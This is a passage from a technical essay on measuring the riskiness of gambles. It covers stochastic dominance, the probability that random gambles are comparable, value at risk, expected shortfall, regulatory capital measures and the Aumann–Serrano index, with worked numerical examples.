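Hart calls stochastic dominance "a very partial order" and says that most pairs of gambles are incomparable. Caballé and Esteban infer from how demanding the condition is that it ranks only a very small subset of pairs. Heller and Schreiber also say that "most" pairs are incomparable, but put the word in quotation marks. None of the three papers proves that most pairs are incomparable, and "most" has no definite meaning until we say how to draw gambles at random.

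One natural way to make "most" precise is to consider gambles with n equally likely outcomes and the same total, measuring outcomes as final wealth so that none is negative. Each gamble is then a division of that total among n cases, and we can draw gambles uniformly at random from all such divisions. X dominates Y exactly when, for every k, X's k lowest outcomes add up to at least as much as Y's k lowest. Mathematicians then say that Y's list of outcomes majorizes X's.

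With two outcomes, every pair is ranked, because each gamble is the common average plus or minus some amount, and the one with the smaller amount dominates.

With three outcomes, most pairs of gambles are ranked. Only two numbers matter for each gamble, its lowest outcome and the sum of its two lowest. As fractions of the total, these are the coordinates of a point drawn uniformly from the triangle with corners (0, 0), (0, 1/2) and (1/3, 2/3). One gamble dominates another when both of its coordinates are at least as large. Integrating over the triangle gives a probability of exactly 3/4 that two random gambles are ranked.

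The probability that two random gambles can be ranked tends to zero as the number of outcomes grows. Cunden, Facchi and colleagues proved this in *Generic aspects of the resource theory of quantum coherence* (2020). Their paper is about quantum physics, where majorization determines whether one quantum state can be converted into another, but the theorem is about random lists of numbers and applies equally to gambles.

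The proof needs only the lowest outcomes. When n is large, a random gamble's lowest outcomes behave like the running totals of independent random steps. The difference between two gambles' lowest outcomes is then a random walk, and the difference between the sums of their k lowest outcomes is the running total of that walk. Dominance requires this running total never to change sign, but with probability one it eventually does. So even agents who look only at the worst few outcomes will disagree about almost all pairs when n is large.

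This argument doesn't show how fast the probability of a ranking falls. The same physicists simulated a million pairs at each size from n = 2 to n = 1,024 and found that it falls roughly as n^(−0.405), so each doubling of the number of outcomes cuts it by about a quarter. If this rate held from n = 2, where every pair is ranked, fewer than half of the pairs would be ranked beyond roughly ten outcomes, and about 8% at 1,024.

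The proved rate is much weaker. Jain, Kwan and Michelen showed in *Entangled states are typically incomparable* (2024) that the probability of a pair being ranked is at most a constant times (n / log n)^(−1/16). They do not expect this exponent to be the best possible. Even if the constant were 1, the bound would fall below a half only once n exceeded about 900,000. For gambles with tens or hundreds of outcomes, the evidence that most pairs are unranked therefore comes from simulation.

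The theorem is easy to read too much into, because random pairs come very close to being ranked, as Cunden, Czartowski and colleagues (2024) proved in *Relative volume of comparable pairs under semigroup majorization*. For any fixed margin, such as 1%, the probability tends to 1 as n grows that, for every k, the k highest outcomes of one gamble add up to at least 99% of the sum of the k highest outcomes of the other. A random division into many parts almost always has about the same shape, so two random gambles are nearly identical. Small differences keep them from being ranked, whereas A and B differ greatly.

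The near-agreement does not extend to the worst outcomes. In the 2020 simulations, the ratio between the sums of the two gambles' k lowest outcomes did not settle at 1 for every k, even for large n. An agent who cares only about the few worst outcomes may therefore see a large proportional difference between two gambles that look almost identical to everyone else.

Another way to draw gambles is to fix a list of N prizes and choose their probabilities at random. Fried (2019), in *The probability that two random points on the n-probability simplex are comparable*, proved that first-order dominance ranks two such gambles with probability 2/N, which is 2/3 for three prizes and 1/5 for ten.

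The cumulative distribution functions of two gambles can be compared at the N − 1 places below the top prize. The number of places at which a given gamble has the lower value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to N − 1. First-order dominance ranks the pair only in the two extreme cases, so the probability of a ranking is 2/N. Second-order dominance also ranks some other pairs, so for gambles drawn this way 2/N is only a lower limit on its probability of ranking a pair. Cunden and colleagues (2024) use the same counting argument to extend the first-order result to other ways of drawing the probabilities.

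### No index matches every agent

When a pair of gambles is unranked, some risk-averse agents strictly prefer one gamble and others strictly prefer the other. The agents with α = 0.1 and α = 1, for example, rank A and B in opposite orders. No risk index can match both agents' choices, because it can order the pair only one way. The same is true for any set that includes two agents and a pair of gambles they strictly disagree about. The set of all risk-averse agents and all gambles includes these two agents and A and B, so no index is consistent for all agents and all gambles.

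The argument holds for any form of index, whether or not it is continuous, easy to compute or expressed in money. It also holds for decisions other than a choice between the two gambles. The table adds a third decision to the two in which agents have already disagreed about A and B.

| Decision | Agent who finds A more attractive | Agent who finds B more attractive |
|---|---|---|
| Choose one of the two | Exponential, α = 0.1 | Exponential, α = 1 |
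| Accept or reject each one | Exponential, α = 0.12: accepts only A | Logarithmic, wealth 7: accepts only B |
| Decide how many units to take | Exponential, α = 0.01: 6.4 units of A, 4.8 of B | Square-root utility, wealth 60: 8 units of A, 11 of B |

A unit here means the gamble as it stands, so taking 8 units of A means losing 24 or gaining 40.

When the decision is a choice between gambles, a set of gambles has a consistent index for all strictly risk-averse agents (those whose utility has a negative second derivative everywhere) exactly when dominance ranks every pair in the set. If every pair is ranked, all these agents put the gambles in the same order, so a consistent index exists. If some pair is unranked, each gamble in it has the smaller gap at some threshold, so two debtors disagree about the pair. Agents with slightly smoothed versions of the debtors' utility functions are strictly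 risk-averse and also disagree, so no consistent index exists. The set containing A and A′ therefore has a consistent index, but the set containing A and its double does not.

This equivalence holds only for choices between gambles. Heller and Schreiber note that even when one gamble dominates another, risk-averse agents may disagree about other decisions, such as how much to invest in each.

Heller and Schreiber doubt how objective a risk index can be because of this negative result, and they extend the doubt to indices based on a rule for avoiding bankruptcy. Variance is objective in the sense that everyone who calculates it gets the same number, but this standard is easy to meet, since the largest possible gain meets it too. Axioms or a bankruptcy rule may give a reason to call one of A and B riskier, but the reason cannot be that all risk-averse agents would choose the other.

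## Indices that never contradict the shared ranking

No index can match the choices of every risk-averse agent, but an index can avoid contradicting the preferences they all share. It must not rate A as riskier than A′, because every risk-averse agent likes A at least as much as A′, but it can order A and B by any rule. Aumann and Serrano call stochastic dominance the least controversial notion of riskiness, and they see completing this partial order as an advantage of their own index. On this view, the index is right wherever risk-averse agents agree, and a definite answer on the other pairs is more useful than none, even if not everyone would choose the gamble with the lower number.

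### How easily an index meets the condition

We can build an index from any agent whose utility is increasing and strictly concave by fixing their wealth and giving each gamble the negative of their average utility. If X dominates Y, this agent likes X at least as much as Y, so X never gets a higher number than Y.

With exponential utility and α = 0.1, the index is the average of e^(−0.1g), which is 0.978 for A and 0.995 for B. With α = 1, it is the average of e^(−g), which is 10.05 for A and 2.38 for B. Both indices respect dominance, but B is riskier on the first and A on the second. Every positive α gives another such index, so there are infinitely many.

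The index with α = 1 is Sarin's measure of perceived risk. Aumann and Serrano point out that, oddly, it can fall when a gamble's stakes double. A gamble that loses 1 with probability 0.01 and gains 2 otherwise scores 0.16, but the same gamble with doubled stakes scores 0.09. The score falls because the agent with α = 1 likes the gamble and prefers the larger stakes. An index built from one agent's utility therefore measures how unattractive a gamble is to that agent, rather than how risky it is in the ordinary sense.

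Cruder rules also meet the condition. One is the largest possible loss, since a dominating gamble's worst outcome is never lower than that of the gamble it dominates. Aumann and Serrano's stricter condition requires the dominating gamble to get a strictly lower number. The largest loss fails this test because it is 3 for both A and A′. The index of an agent with strictly concave utility passes it.

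### Variance and the Sharpe ratio

Variance is reliable only between gambles with the same average. If we raise A's gain from 5 to 9, everyone who likes money prefers the new gamble, but the variance rises from 16 to 36. Variance can therefore contradict even first-order dominance. Aumann and Serrano quote Hanoch and Levy, who wrote in 1970 that identifying riskiness with variance is "clearly unsound".

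Investors often judge a portfolio by its Sharpe ratio, which is the mean outcome divided by the standard deviation (the square root of the variance). A lower ratio is worse, so its reciprocal, the standard deviation divided by the mean, could serve as a risk index. This index is 4 for A and 5.29 for B. If A's gain rises to 9, the index correctly falls to 2.

Aumann and Serrano give a case that the standard deviation divided by the mean gets wrong. One gamble loses 1 with probability 0.02 and gains 1 with probability 0.98. Another loses 1 with probability 0.02, gains 1 with probability 0.49 and gains 2 with probability 0.49. The second gamble only replaces half of the first's chance of gaining 1 with a chance of gaining 2, but its index is 0.42, against 0.29 for the first. The change multiplies the mean by 1.5 and the standard deviation by 2.2, because the standard deviation counts variation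 among gains as well as between gains and losses. Adding a small sure amount to the second gamble would make it certain to pay more than the first, and it would still have the higher index.

The ratio never contradicts the shared ranking for normally distributed gambles with positive means. One such gamble dominates another exactly when its mean is at least as high and its variance is no higher, so its ratio can't be higher either. Dividing the variance by the mean instead gives an index that suits very short-term investments.

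### Value at risk and expected shortfall

Value at risk never reverses first-order dominance. If X is no more likely than Y to end at or below any given amount, then X's fifth percentile is at least as high as Y's, so its 95% value at risk is no higher. But a percentile can reverse second-order dominance, as Ogryczak and Ruszczyński note.

Suppose a fund loses 10 with probability 6% and otherwise gains 1. The manager changes the portfolio so that it loses 15 with probability 4%, breaks even with probability 2% and otherwise gains 1. This is a mean-preserving spread, so every risk-averse agent dislikes the change. But the 95% value at risk falls from 10 to 0, because the chance of a loss is now below 5%. A manager whose value at risk is close to a legal cap therefore has a reason to make the change. Mao and Wang (2019), in *Risk Aversion in Regulatory Capital Principles*, stress this incentive.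 A firm can cut its capital requirement by choosing the risk with the lower value under the regulator's measure, so the measure influences which risks the firm takes as well as how much capital it holds.

At the 99% level, value at risk ranks these two portfolios correctly, with values of 10 and 15. According to *Consistent measures of risk*, a discussion paper from the Financial Markets Group, some downside measures agree with second-order dominance only far enough into the tail. How far depends on the gambles, so no fixed level works for all of them. If we divide the probabilities of the bad outcomes by five, the 99% value at risk also ranks the portfolios incorrectly.

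Expected shortfall, the average loss over the worst fraction p of cases, avoids this mistake. Over the worst 5% of cases it is 10 for the original portfolio and 12 for the altered one. It never reverses the shared ranking, because the dominating gamble's average loss over the worst cases is no larger at any p. But it can tie, as it does for A and A′, which both have an expected shortfall of 3 over the worst half of cases.

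Expected shortfall must average exactly the worst 5% of cases. Tail conditional expectation, a similar measure, averages all outcomes at or below the fifth percentile, which can cover more than 5% of cases. It is the only downside measure that *Consistent measures of risk* finds to fail first-order dominance. For example, suppose a gamble loses 10 with probability 4%, loses 1 with probability 6% and gains 5 with probability 90%. The fifth percentile is −1, and the average loss at or below it is 4.6. If we turn most of the small losses into gains, so that the gamble loses 1 with probability only 2%, the average loss rises to 7, because there are fewer small losses to dilute the large one. The expected shortfall over the worst 5% is 8.2 in both cases.

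The table applies these indices to Gambles A and B. A negative expected shortfall means that the worst cases average a gain.

| Index | A | B | Riskier gamble | Respects first-order dominance | Respects second-order dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 16 | 28 | B | no | no |
| Standard deviation / mean | 4 | 5.29 | B | no | no |
| 95% value at risk | 3 | 1 | A | yes | no |
| Expected shortfall, worst 1/2 | 3 | 1 | A | yes | yes |
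| Expected shortfall, worst 7/8 | −0.43 | 1 | B | yes | yes |
| Average of e^(−0.1g) | 0.978 | 0.995 | B | yes | yes |
| Average of e^(−g) | 10.05 | 2.38 | A | yes | yes |

Requiring an index to respect dominance rules out the first three rows, but the other four still don't all rank A and B in the same order. Expected shortfall ranks A as less risky only when the tail fraction exceeds 2/3. Dominance gives no reason to prefer one fraction to another, so choosing one is a judgement about how much the worst cases matter.

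One agent who makes that judgement follows Yaari's model, with a probability weighting f that is zero up to a probability of 1 − p and then rises in a straight line to 1. This agent ignores the best 1 − p of cases and values a gamble at its average over the rest. With p = 7/8, f(1/2) is 3/7, so the agent values A at −3 + 8 × 3/7 = 0.43, which is A's expected shortfall with the sign reversed. Because f is convex, the agent is strongly risk-averse and follows the shared ranking.

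Ma and Wong (2013), in *Stochastic Dominance and Risk Measure*, ask whether the choices of particular groups of rational investors can support an objective measure of risk. They offer such support for value at risk and for expected shortfall, which they call conditional value at risk.

### Scoring the average and the risk together

Investors rarely choose the gamble with the lowest risk number regardless of its average. A mean-risk model gives each gamble the score

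average − k × risk

where k is the weight on risk. Harry Markowitz's 1952 model of portfolio choice uses variance as the risk, and no positive k makes that model safe. A coin toss for a prize of M or nothing has an average of M/2 and a variance of M²/4, so its score is negative once M exceeds 2/k. With k = 0.1, a free coin toss for 30 scores −7.5, which is worse than the zero for getting nothing.

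Ogryczak and Ruszczyński (1999), in *From stochastic dominance to mean-risk models*, show that other measures of spread avoid this problem as long as k is at most 1. One is the absolute semideviation, which is the average amount by which a gamble falls short of its own average. This is the gap at a threshold equal to the average, so the proof takes only a few steps. If X dominates Y, X has the higher average (or the same one), and X's gap is no larger than Y's at every threshold, including X's average. Raising the threshold from Y's average to X's adds at most the difference between the two averages to Y's gap. Therefore

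semideviation of X ≤ semideviation of Y + (average of X − average of Y)

Rearranging this shows that X's average minus its semideviation is at least as high as Y's. Since X's average is also at least as high, the same holds when the semideviation is multiplied by any k between 0 and 1.

The weight k cannot exceed 1 without contradicting the shared ranking. A free coin toss for 1 or nothing has an average of 0.5 and a semideviation of 0.25, so with k = 3 it scores −0.25 and ranks below receiving nothing, which scores 0. Any k above 1 gives the same absurd result if the chance of the prize is small enough.

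Ogryczak and Ruszczyński prove the same limit for the standard semideviation, which is the square root of the mean squared shortfall below the average. The absolute semideviation is 2 for A and 1.75 for B, and the standard semideviation is 2.83 for A and 1.87 for B. A is riskier by both semideviations but B is riskier by variance, because the semideviations ignore how far B's gain of 15 lies above the average.

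Very different gambles can also have the same absolute semideviation. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński compare a gamble that gains or loses 20 with equal chances and one that gains or loses 1,000 with probability 0.01 each and otherwise pays nothing. Both average zero and have an absolute semideviation of 10, although the first dominates the second. They suggest breaking such ties by variance, which is reliable here because the averages are equal.

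In practice, variance may do less harm than the coin toss suggests. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński cite a 1972 comparison by Porter and Gaumnitz of more than 900 portfolios of securities picked at random from a Chicago price file. Choices based on mean and variance were similar to those based on dominance, except that the mean-variance method tended to keep some portfolios with a low average and low variance that dominance eliminated. This is partly because a small enough weight on the standard deviation is safe when no gamble's best outcome lies too many standard deviations above its average. A's best outcome is 1 standard deviation above its average, and B's is 2.65. Among gambles where this distance is at most 2.65, any weight below 1/2.65, or about 0.38, is safe.

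### Capital requirements

Bank and insurance regulators use risk measures to set how much capital a firm must hold. Mao and Wang therefore study monetary risk measures, whose values are amounts of cash. Such a measure must not fall when losses get larger, and adding a sure amount m to the portfolio must lower it by m. Value at risk and expected shortfall are both monetary risk measures.

Mao and Wang give a regulatory reason to respect the shared ranking. If a firm holds capital K and loses more than that, the excess falls on others, such as taxpayers and policyholders. The average excess is the portfolio's gap at a threshold of −K. If one portfolio has a larger average excess than another for every K, the regulator should require at least as much capital for it. This rule is equivalent to respecting second-order dominance. It is also equivalent to the condition that pooling two risks never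 requires more capital than pooling two risks with the same distributions that always rise and fall together.

They then prove that a measure of bounded risks has these properties if and only if it has the form

capital(X) = min over benchmarks of [ max over p of (ES(X, p) − ceiling(p)) ]

where ES(X, p) is X's expected shortfall over the worst fraction p of cases. A benchmark is a list of ceilings on expected shortfall, one for each tail fraction, and the regulator can leave some fractions without a ceiling. The expression in square brackets is the cash needed to bring every shortfall under its ceiling. A firm has to satisfy only one benchmark, so it pays for the cheapest.

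The table shows two benchmarks, each with ceilings at only two fractions. A ceiling of −0.25 means those cases must average a gain of at least 0.25.

| Benchmark | Ceiling, worst 1/2 | Ceiling, worst 7/8 | Capital for A | Capital for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Second | 3 | −0.25 | 0 | 1.25 |

A regulator who accepts only the first benchmark requires 2 for A, to reduce its shortfall over the worst half from 3 to 1, and 1 for B. A regulator who accepts either benchmark requires nothing for A and 1 for B. The two regulators agree wherever all risk-averse agents agree, but they rank A and B in opposite orders.

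Any measure of this form respects dominance, since expected shortfall does at every fraction. Conversely, if a measure respects dominance, any gamble that dominates an acceptable one, meaning one that needs no extra capital, must also be acceptable. So the capital for X is the smallest amount of cash that makes X dominate some acceptable gamble, and each acceptable gamble's expected shortfalls can serve as a benchmark.

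The theorem covers many more measures than expected shortfall. Suppose ten experts assess a portfolio, each using a measure that depends only on the portfolio's distribution and never penalises diversification. Mao and Wang show that the second-highest of their figures is a measure that respects dominance, although it can penalise diversification. The same is true of the lowest price when several insurers compete. In general, the measures that respect dominance are the minimums of sets of measures like the experts'. *Monetary Risk Measures* (Jia, Xia and Zhao, 2020) gives a related result in which the measures being minimised need to reward diversification only among risks that rise and fall together.

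### How many numbers an exact match needs

None of these indices reproduces the shared ranking, because each one ranks A against B, which the shared ranking leaves unranked. Reproducing it takes a family of indices and the rule that X ranks at least as high as Y only when it does so on every index in the family. Expected shortfall at every tail fraction is one such family, and the debtors' average utilities at every threshold are another.

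Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok found the conditions under which an incomplete ranking of lotteries has this form. Leonetti, in *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries*, writes the rule for lotteries p and q as

p is at least as good as q if and only if the average of u under p is at least the average of u under q, for every u in a set U

For countably many possible outcomes, Leonetti characterises the rankings that have such a set of functions and shows that the set is essentially unique. Different sets can still produce the same ranking. For example, the set of all increasing concave functions produces the same ranking as the much smaller set of debtors' functions, because positive combinations of the debtors' functions give all the others.

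No finite list of utility functions can reproduce the dominance ranking. Suppose the list has five. Fixing a gamble's expected utility under each, and requiring its probabilities to add up to 1, puts six linear conditions on those probabilities. A gamble on seven fixed outcomes has seven probabilities, so two different gambles can meet the same six conditions. All five agents value these two gambles equally, so the list ranks each as at least as good as the other, but dominance never ranks two different gambles in both directions.

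### Whose judgement the index expresses

An index that respects dominance avoids rankings that every risk-averse person would reject. On pairs like A and B, however, its ranking reflects a particular person's preferences. The average of e^(−g) matches the preferences of an agent with α = 1, expected shortfall matches those of someone who ignores the best cases, and Mao and Wang's formula matches those of whoever wrote the benchmarks.

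One reply is that a regulator needs an answer for every pair. In *Meyer Risk Measures*, which studies measures tied to a threshold utility function, Laudagé and Liebrich (2026) call incompleteness a significant drawback of dominance and note that a risk measure always leads to a decision. Capital rules also need an amount for each bank, which dominance doesn't supply. According to a Federal Reserve (2025) staff note, risk-based requirements ensure that banks taking bigger risks fund themselves with more capital, so that they bear more of the cost their failure could impose on others. Mao and Wang add that a regulator answers to taxpayers and policyholders while a firm answers mainly to its shareholders, so nobody should expect the regulator's number to match the firm's preferences.

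This is a good reason to have an index, but the objection still holds. The regulator's number is a policy choice, and two competent regulators with the same data could choose different tail fractions.

A regulator who only has to permit or forbid portfolios also doesn't need a complete ranking. The regulator can name one benchmark gamble and permit whatever dominates it. Suppose the benchmark loses 3 with probability 1/2, gains 5/3 with probability 3/8 and gains 15 with probability 1/8. Both A and B dominate it, so the rule permits both and leaves the choice between them to a pension fund's members. The rule forbids a gamble that loses 0.1 or gains 2 with equal chances, even though it seems safer, because its average is just below the benchmark's. The regulator can permit that gamble by adding a second benchmark, but choosing one requires another judgement about which risks are acceptable.

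## The Aumann–Serrano index: the risk aversion at which a gamble is refused

Infinitely many indices respect stochastic dominance, and they don't all rank A and B the same way. To choose among them, Aumann and Serrano start from a remark by the economists Mark Machina and Michael Rothschild that "risk is what risk-averters hate". If so, less risk-averse people should be willing to take riskier gambles. Aumann and Serrano make this an axiom, and adding a second axiom about scale leaves only one index, apart from the choice of unit.

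### The two axioms

The condition depends on what it means for one agent to be more risk-averse than another. Suppose that any gamble agent i would take at even one level of wealth is a gamble agent j would take however rich or poor they were. Aumann and Serrano then call i "uniformly no less risk-averse" than j. If this holds for i and j but not with the two swapped, i is uniformly more risk-averse than j. They prove that i is uniformly no less risk-averse than j exactly when i's lowest absolute risk aversion, over all levels of wealth, is at least as high as j's highest.

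The "uniformly more risk-averse" relation doesn't rank every pair of agents. The exponential agent with α = 1 is uniformly more risk-averse than the one with α = 0.1. But if a third agent's absolute risk aversion falls from 0.2 to 0.05 as they get richer, neither this agent nor the one with α = 0.1 is uniformly more risk-averse than the other, because the third agent is more cautious when poor and less cautious when rich.

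The axioms for an index Q are as follows.

- **Duality:** if i is uniformly more risk-averse than j, i accepts g at wealth w, and Q(g) > Q(h), then j accepts h at wealth w.
- **Positive homogeneity:** Q(tg) = t × Q(g) for every positive number t.

Homogeneity means that doubling a gamble's stakes doubles its riskiness. Duality means that if the more cautious of two agents accepts the riskier of two gambles, the less cautious agent accepts the less risky one.

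Duality already rules out some indices that respect dominance. Expected shortfall over the worst half of cases, for example, ranks A as riskier than B. An exponential agent with α = 0.125 accepts A. If A were riskier, duality would require an exponential agent with α = 0.115, who is uniformly less risk-averse, to accept B, but that agent refuses it.

### The theorem and its proof

Aumann and Serrano's main result, Theorem A, is that every gamble g has exactly one positive number R(g) for which

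average of e^(−g/R(g)) = 1

The index R satisfies both axioms, and any other index that satisfies them is a positive multiple of R.

An exponential agent accepts g when the average of e^(−αg) is below 1, so an agent with α = 1/R(g) is indifferent. The index R(g) is therefore the reciprocal of the constant absolute risk aversion at which an agent stops accepting the gamble. The table shows the average of e^(−αg) for our two gambles.

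| α | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.970 | 0.978 | 0.991 | 1.020 | 1.095 |
| B | 1 | 0.979 | 0.995 | 1.007 | 1.030 | 1.075 |

The average passes 1 at α ≈ 0.131 for A and α ≈ 0.109 for B. The index is therefore about 7.7 for A and 9.2 for B, so B is riskier. Exponential agents whose α lies between these two values accept A and refuse B, and no exponential agent accepts B and refuses A. The exponential agents who prefer B to A would refuse both.

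Each row of the table returns to 1 only once, and the same is true of every gamble with a positive average outcome and a possible loss. The average of e^(−αg) is a convex function of α. It starts at 1 with a slope of minus the gamble's average outcome, so it falls at first. It eventually grows without limit because a loss is possible. A convex curve that falls at first can return to its starting height only once.

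We can compare exponential agents by writing their utility as (1 − e^(−αx))/α, where x is the change in wealth. Every such function has value 0 and slope 1 at x = 0. Raising α from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the utility of gaining 5 from 3.93 to 3.16 and the utility of losing 3 from −3.50 to −4.11. The function with the higher α lies below the other everywhere except at zero, so an agent with a lower α accepts every gamble that an agent with a higher α accepts.

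The same nesting works for agents whose utility is not exponential. Any agent's utility can be rescaled to have value 0 and slope 1 at their current wealth. If their absolute risk aversion is always at least a, their rescaled utility is never above the exponential function with α = a. If their absolute risk aversion is always at most b, their rescaled utility is never below the exponential function with α = b.

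Now suppose that i is uniformly more risk-averse than j, that i accepts g, and that R(g) > R(h). Let a be i's lowest absolute risk aversion and b be j's highest. Since i accepts g, so does the exponential agent with α = a, which means a < 1/R(g). Then

b ≤ a < 1/R(g) < 1/R(h)

so the exponential agent with α = b accepts h, and so does j. This proves that R satisfies duality.

No ranking other than R's satisfies both duality and homogeneity. If an index orders some pair of gambles the opposite way to R, there are two exponential agents, with values of α between the two cut-offs, whose choices violate duality just as those of the agents with α = 0.125 and α = 0.115 did. If an index instead gave A and B the same number, then by homogeneity it would give a lower number to B with its stakes cut by 1%. The agent with α = 0.115 would still refuse this smaller B, which again violates duality.

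Homogeneity then fixes the ratios between index values. Multiplying A's stakes by 1.2 gives a gamble with the same R as B, about 9.2. Any index that ranks gambles as R does must give these two the same value, and if it is homogeneous, that value is 1.2 times A's. The same argument works for any pair of gambles, so every such index is a multiple of R.

Aumann and Serrano show that neither axiom is enough alone. A gamble's average outcome is homogeneous but violates duality, and R rounded down to a whole number satisfies duality but is not homogeneous. Duality is the more important of the two, because any continuous index that satisfies it and strictly respects first-order dominance must rank gambles as R does.

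### Reading the numbers

R is an amount of money. For example, a gamble that loses $1 with probability 1/e (about 37%) and otherwise gains a very large sum has a riskiness of about $1.

The economist Matthew Rabin asserted in 2000 that most people would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $105. The index R of this bet is about $2,100. Aumann and Serrano prove that an agent with logarithmic utility accepts a gamble if its worst outcome would leave them with more than R, and refuses it if its best outcome would leave them with less than R. A logarithmic agent therefore takes Rabin's bet if they have more than $2,200 and refuses it if they have less than $1,995.

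Bets like this are rare outside laboratories, so Aumann and Serrano suggest looking at whether people accept everyday gambles of similar riskiness. In their example, someone renting a car can pay $100 to insure against a 0.1% chance of losing $20,000. Declining the insurance is equivalent to taking a gamble that loses $19,900 with probability 0.001 and otherwise gains $100. This gamble's riskiness is $7,491, more than three times that of Rabin's bet, so any exponential agent who declines the insurance would accept Rabin's bet.

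### Properties of the index

The table shows how the index responds to changes in Gamble A.

| Gamble | Riskiness |
|---|---|
| A: loses 3 or gains 5 | 7.7 |
| Gain raised to 6 | 6.2 |
| Gain raised without limit | 4.3 |
| Loss raised to 4 | 20.1 |
| A′: the gain of 5 spread to 3 or 7 | 8.3 |
| Two independent tosses of A | 7.7 |
| One toss with doubled stakes | 15.3 |

If one gamble stochastically dominates another, in the first or second order, its index R is strictly lower. The dominating gamble has a lower average of e^(−αg) at every positive α, so that average reaches 1 at a higher α. This is why A′ is riskier than A.

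Losses affect the index much more than gains do. If A's loss rises by 1, the index more than doubles, but no increase in the gain can bring it below 4.3. This happens because e^(−g/R) grows quickly with the size of a loss but can only shrink towards zero as a gain increases, not because Aumann and Serrano built the emphasis into the definition.

Diluting a gamble does not change its riskiness. If we toss a coin and play A only on heads, the average of e^(−αg) is halfway between 1 and its value for A, so both averages equal 1 at the same α. Aumann and Serrano admit that this may sound counterintuitive, but point out that every expected-utility maximiser accepts the diluted gamble exactly when they accept the original.

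That is a good reason if riskiness is meant to describe which gambles people accept. It is less satisfying for a regulator, because a fund with a 1% chance of facing A has far less to lose on average than a fund certain to face it, yet both have an index of 7.7.

Adding independent copies of a gamble doesn't raise the index either. When gambles g and h are independent, the average of e^(−α(g+h)) is the product of their separate averages, so if both equal 1 at some α, the product does too. If their indices differ, the index of the sum lies between them. A pension fund can therefore keep the index of its whole portfolio under a cap by keeping the index of each of its independent investments under that cap.

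For gambles that are not independent, R(g + h) never exceeds R(g) + R(h). The two are equal only when one gamble is a multiple of the other, as when the same toss decides two bets on A. If the second bet on A always comes out the opposite way to the first, the total is a sure gain of 2, which carries no risk. For some cases between these two, Li (2013) shows in *On Aumann and Serrano's Economic Index of Risk* that when two gambles tend to move together, the riskiness of their sum is above the lower of their two indices, and when they tend to move in opposite directions, it is below the higher one.

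For a normally distributed gamble, the average of e^(−αg) is e^(−α × mean + α² × variance/2). This equals 1 when α is twice the mean divided by the variance, so

R = variance / (2 × mean)

The formula gives 8 for A and 14 for B. A's true index is 7.7, close to the formula's value because A's outcomes are symmetric around their average. B's true index is only 9.2, because most of B's variance comes from a large gain.

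### Agents the axiom does not compare

Duality applies only to pairs of agents in which one is more risk-averse than the other, whatever wealth each of them has. Aumann and Serrano regard this as a strength, because an axiom that covers fewer pairs constrains the index less and is easier to accept.

However, the axiom does not cover many actual disagreements. The logarithmic agent with wealth of 7 accepts B and refuses A, although B is riskier. Taking A would leave this agent with between 4 and 12, where their absolute risk aversion runs from 0.25 to 0.08, a range that includes A's cut-off of 0.131. Aumann and Serrano's result determines whether an agent accepts a gamble only when the agent's absolute risk aversion stays on one side of 1/R at every level of wealth the gamble could produce.

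Li shows that the axiom's comparison of risk aversion can be narrowed. Suppose R(h) is no higher than R(g) and i accepts g. Then j accepts h if i's lowest absolute risk aversion across the outcomes of g is at least as high as j's highest across the outcomes of h.

In Li's example, agent i has a constant risk aversion of 0.1. Agent j's risk aversion is close to zero at ordinary wealth but rises towards 0.2 after very large losses, so neither agent is uniformly more risk-averse. One gamble loses 4 with probability 1/4 and gains 2 otherwise, and the other loses 2 or gains 3 with equal chances. The second is less risky, and none of its outcomes brings j near the wealth levels at which j is more risk-averse than i. Since i accepts the first gamble, j must accept the second.

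This extends duality to many more pairs of agents, but it doesn't help with the logarithmic agent, whose risk aversion varies too much within a single gamble. That variation matters less as people's wealth grows relative to the gamble. *A note on Aumann and Serrano's index of riskiness* (2015) reports that for any two gambles there is a wealth threshold above which decision makers who reject the less risky one also reject the riskier one.

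### Why exponential utility?

The index uses the indifference point of an agent with exponential utility, whose attitude to a bet does not depend on wealth. Few people think real attitudes work this way. Aumann and Serrano reply that they derived exponential utility from axioms that apply to every risk-averse agent, rather than assuming it. They add that an objective measure needs a way to judge gambles without reference to wealth.

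The reply is only partly convincing, because independence from wealth is already in the definition of "uniformly more risk-averse". That definition compares what i does at one level of wealth with what j does at every level. Under this definition, an agent is uniformly no less risk-averse than themselves only if their absolute risk aversion is constant.

One can also derive the index without mentioning agents or utility, as Foster and Hart (2013) do from four axioms in *A wealth-requirement axiomatization of riskiness*. The index must depend only on outcomes and probabilities, be homogeneous, and fall when any outcome improves. Under the fourth axiom, if the player follows one particular outcome of g with an independent gamble h that is as risky as g, the whole sequence must also be as risky as g. For example, playing A and then playing it again only after a gain gives −3, 2 or 10 with probabilities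 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and the index of this compound gamble is still 7.7.

Only multiples of R satisfy all four axioms. But the fourth again ignores wealth, since it counts h as equally risky whether or not the player has just won 5. Foster and Hart get different measures when they adjust for the winnings. The exponential function therefore comes from ignoring wealth, and someone who rejects the index for this reason has to say how a risk measure should account for wealth.

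Schreiber (2012), in *Economic Indices of Absolute and Relative Riskiness*, notes that the reciprocal of R also appears in insurance mathematics as the "adjustment coefficient", which governs an insurer's chance of ruin. Homm and Pigorsch (2012), in *An operational interpretation and existence of the Aumann–Serrano index of riskiness*, also connect the index to ruin.

Suppose someone takes the same gamble repeatedly, with independent results and fixed stakes, and let S be their total winnings so far. Because the average of e^(−g/R) is 1, e^(−S/R) starts at 1 and has an average of 1 after every round. If S ever falls to −b or below, e^(−S/R) is at least e^(b/R), so the probability of that happening is at most e^(−b/R). With a reserve of 30, the chance of ever losing it is at most 2.0% for A. For B the bound is 3.8%, and it is exact because B's losses come one unit at a time.

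In general, the gamble with the higher index is more likely to exhaust a reserve, provided the reserve is large enough. This interpretation of the index does not depend on anyone's utility function, but it assumes that the player never reduces the stakes after losses. *A Simple Riskiness Order Leading to the Aumann-Serrano Index of Riskiness* (Hart, 2008) also derives the index by comparing gambles directly.

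### Gambles without an index

The defining equation has no positive solution if the average outcome is zero or negative, or if no loss is possible. Aumann and Serrano extend the index by setting R to infinity in the first case and to zero in the second. This fits the choices of risk-averse agents, but it gives buying a lottery ticket the same risk as betting one's house at roulette. Schnytzer and Westreich, in *A General Index of Inherent Risk*, propose an extension that also covers gambles with negative averages, and apply it to roulette, horse betting and options on financial stocks.

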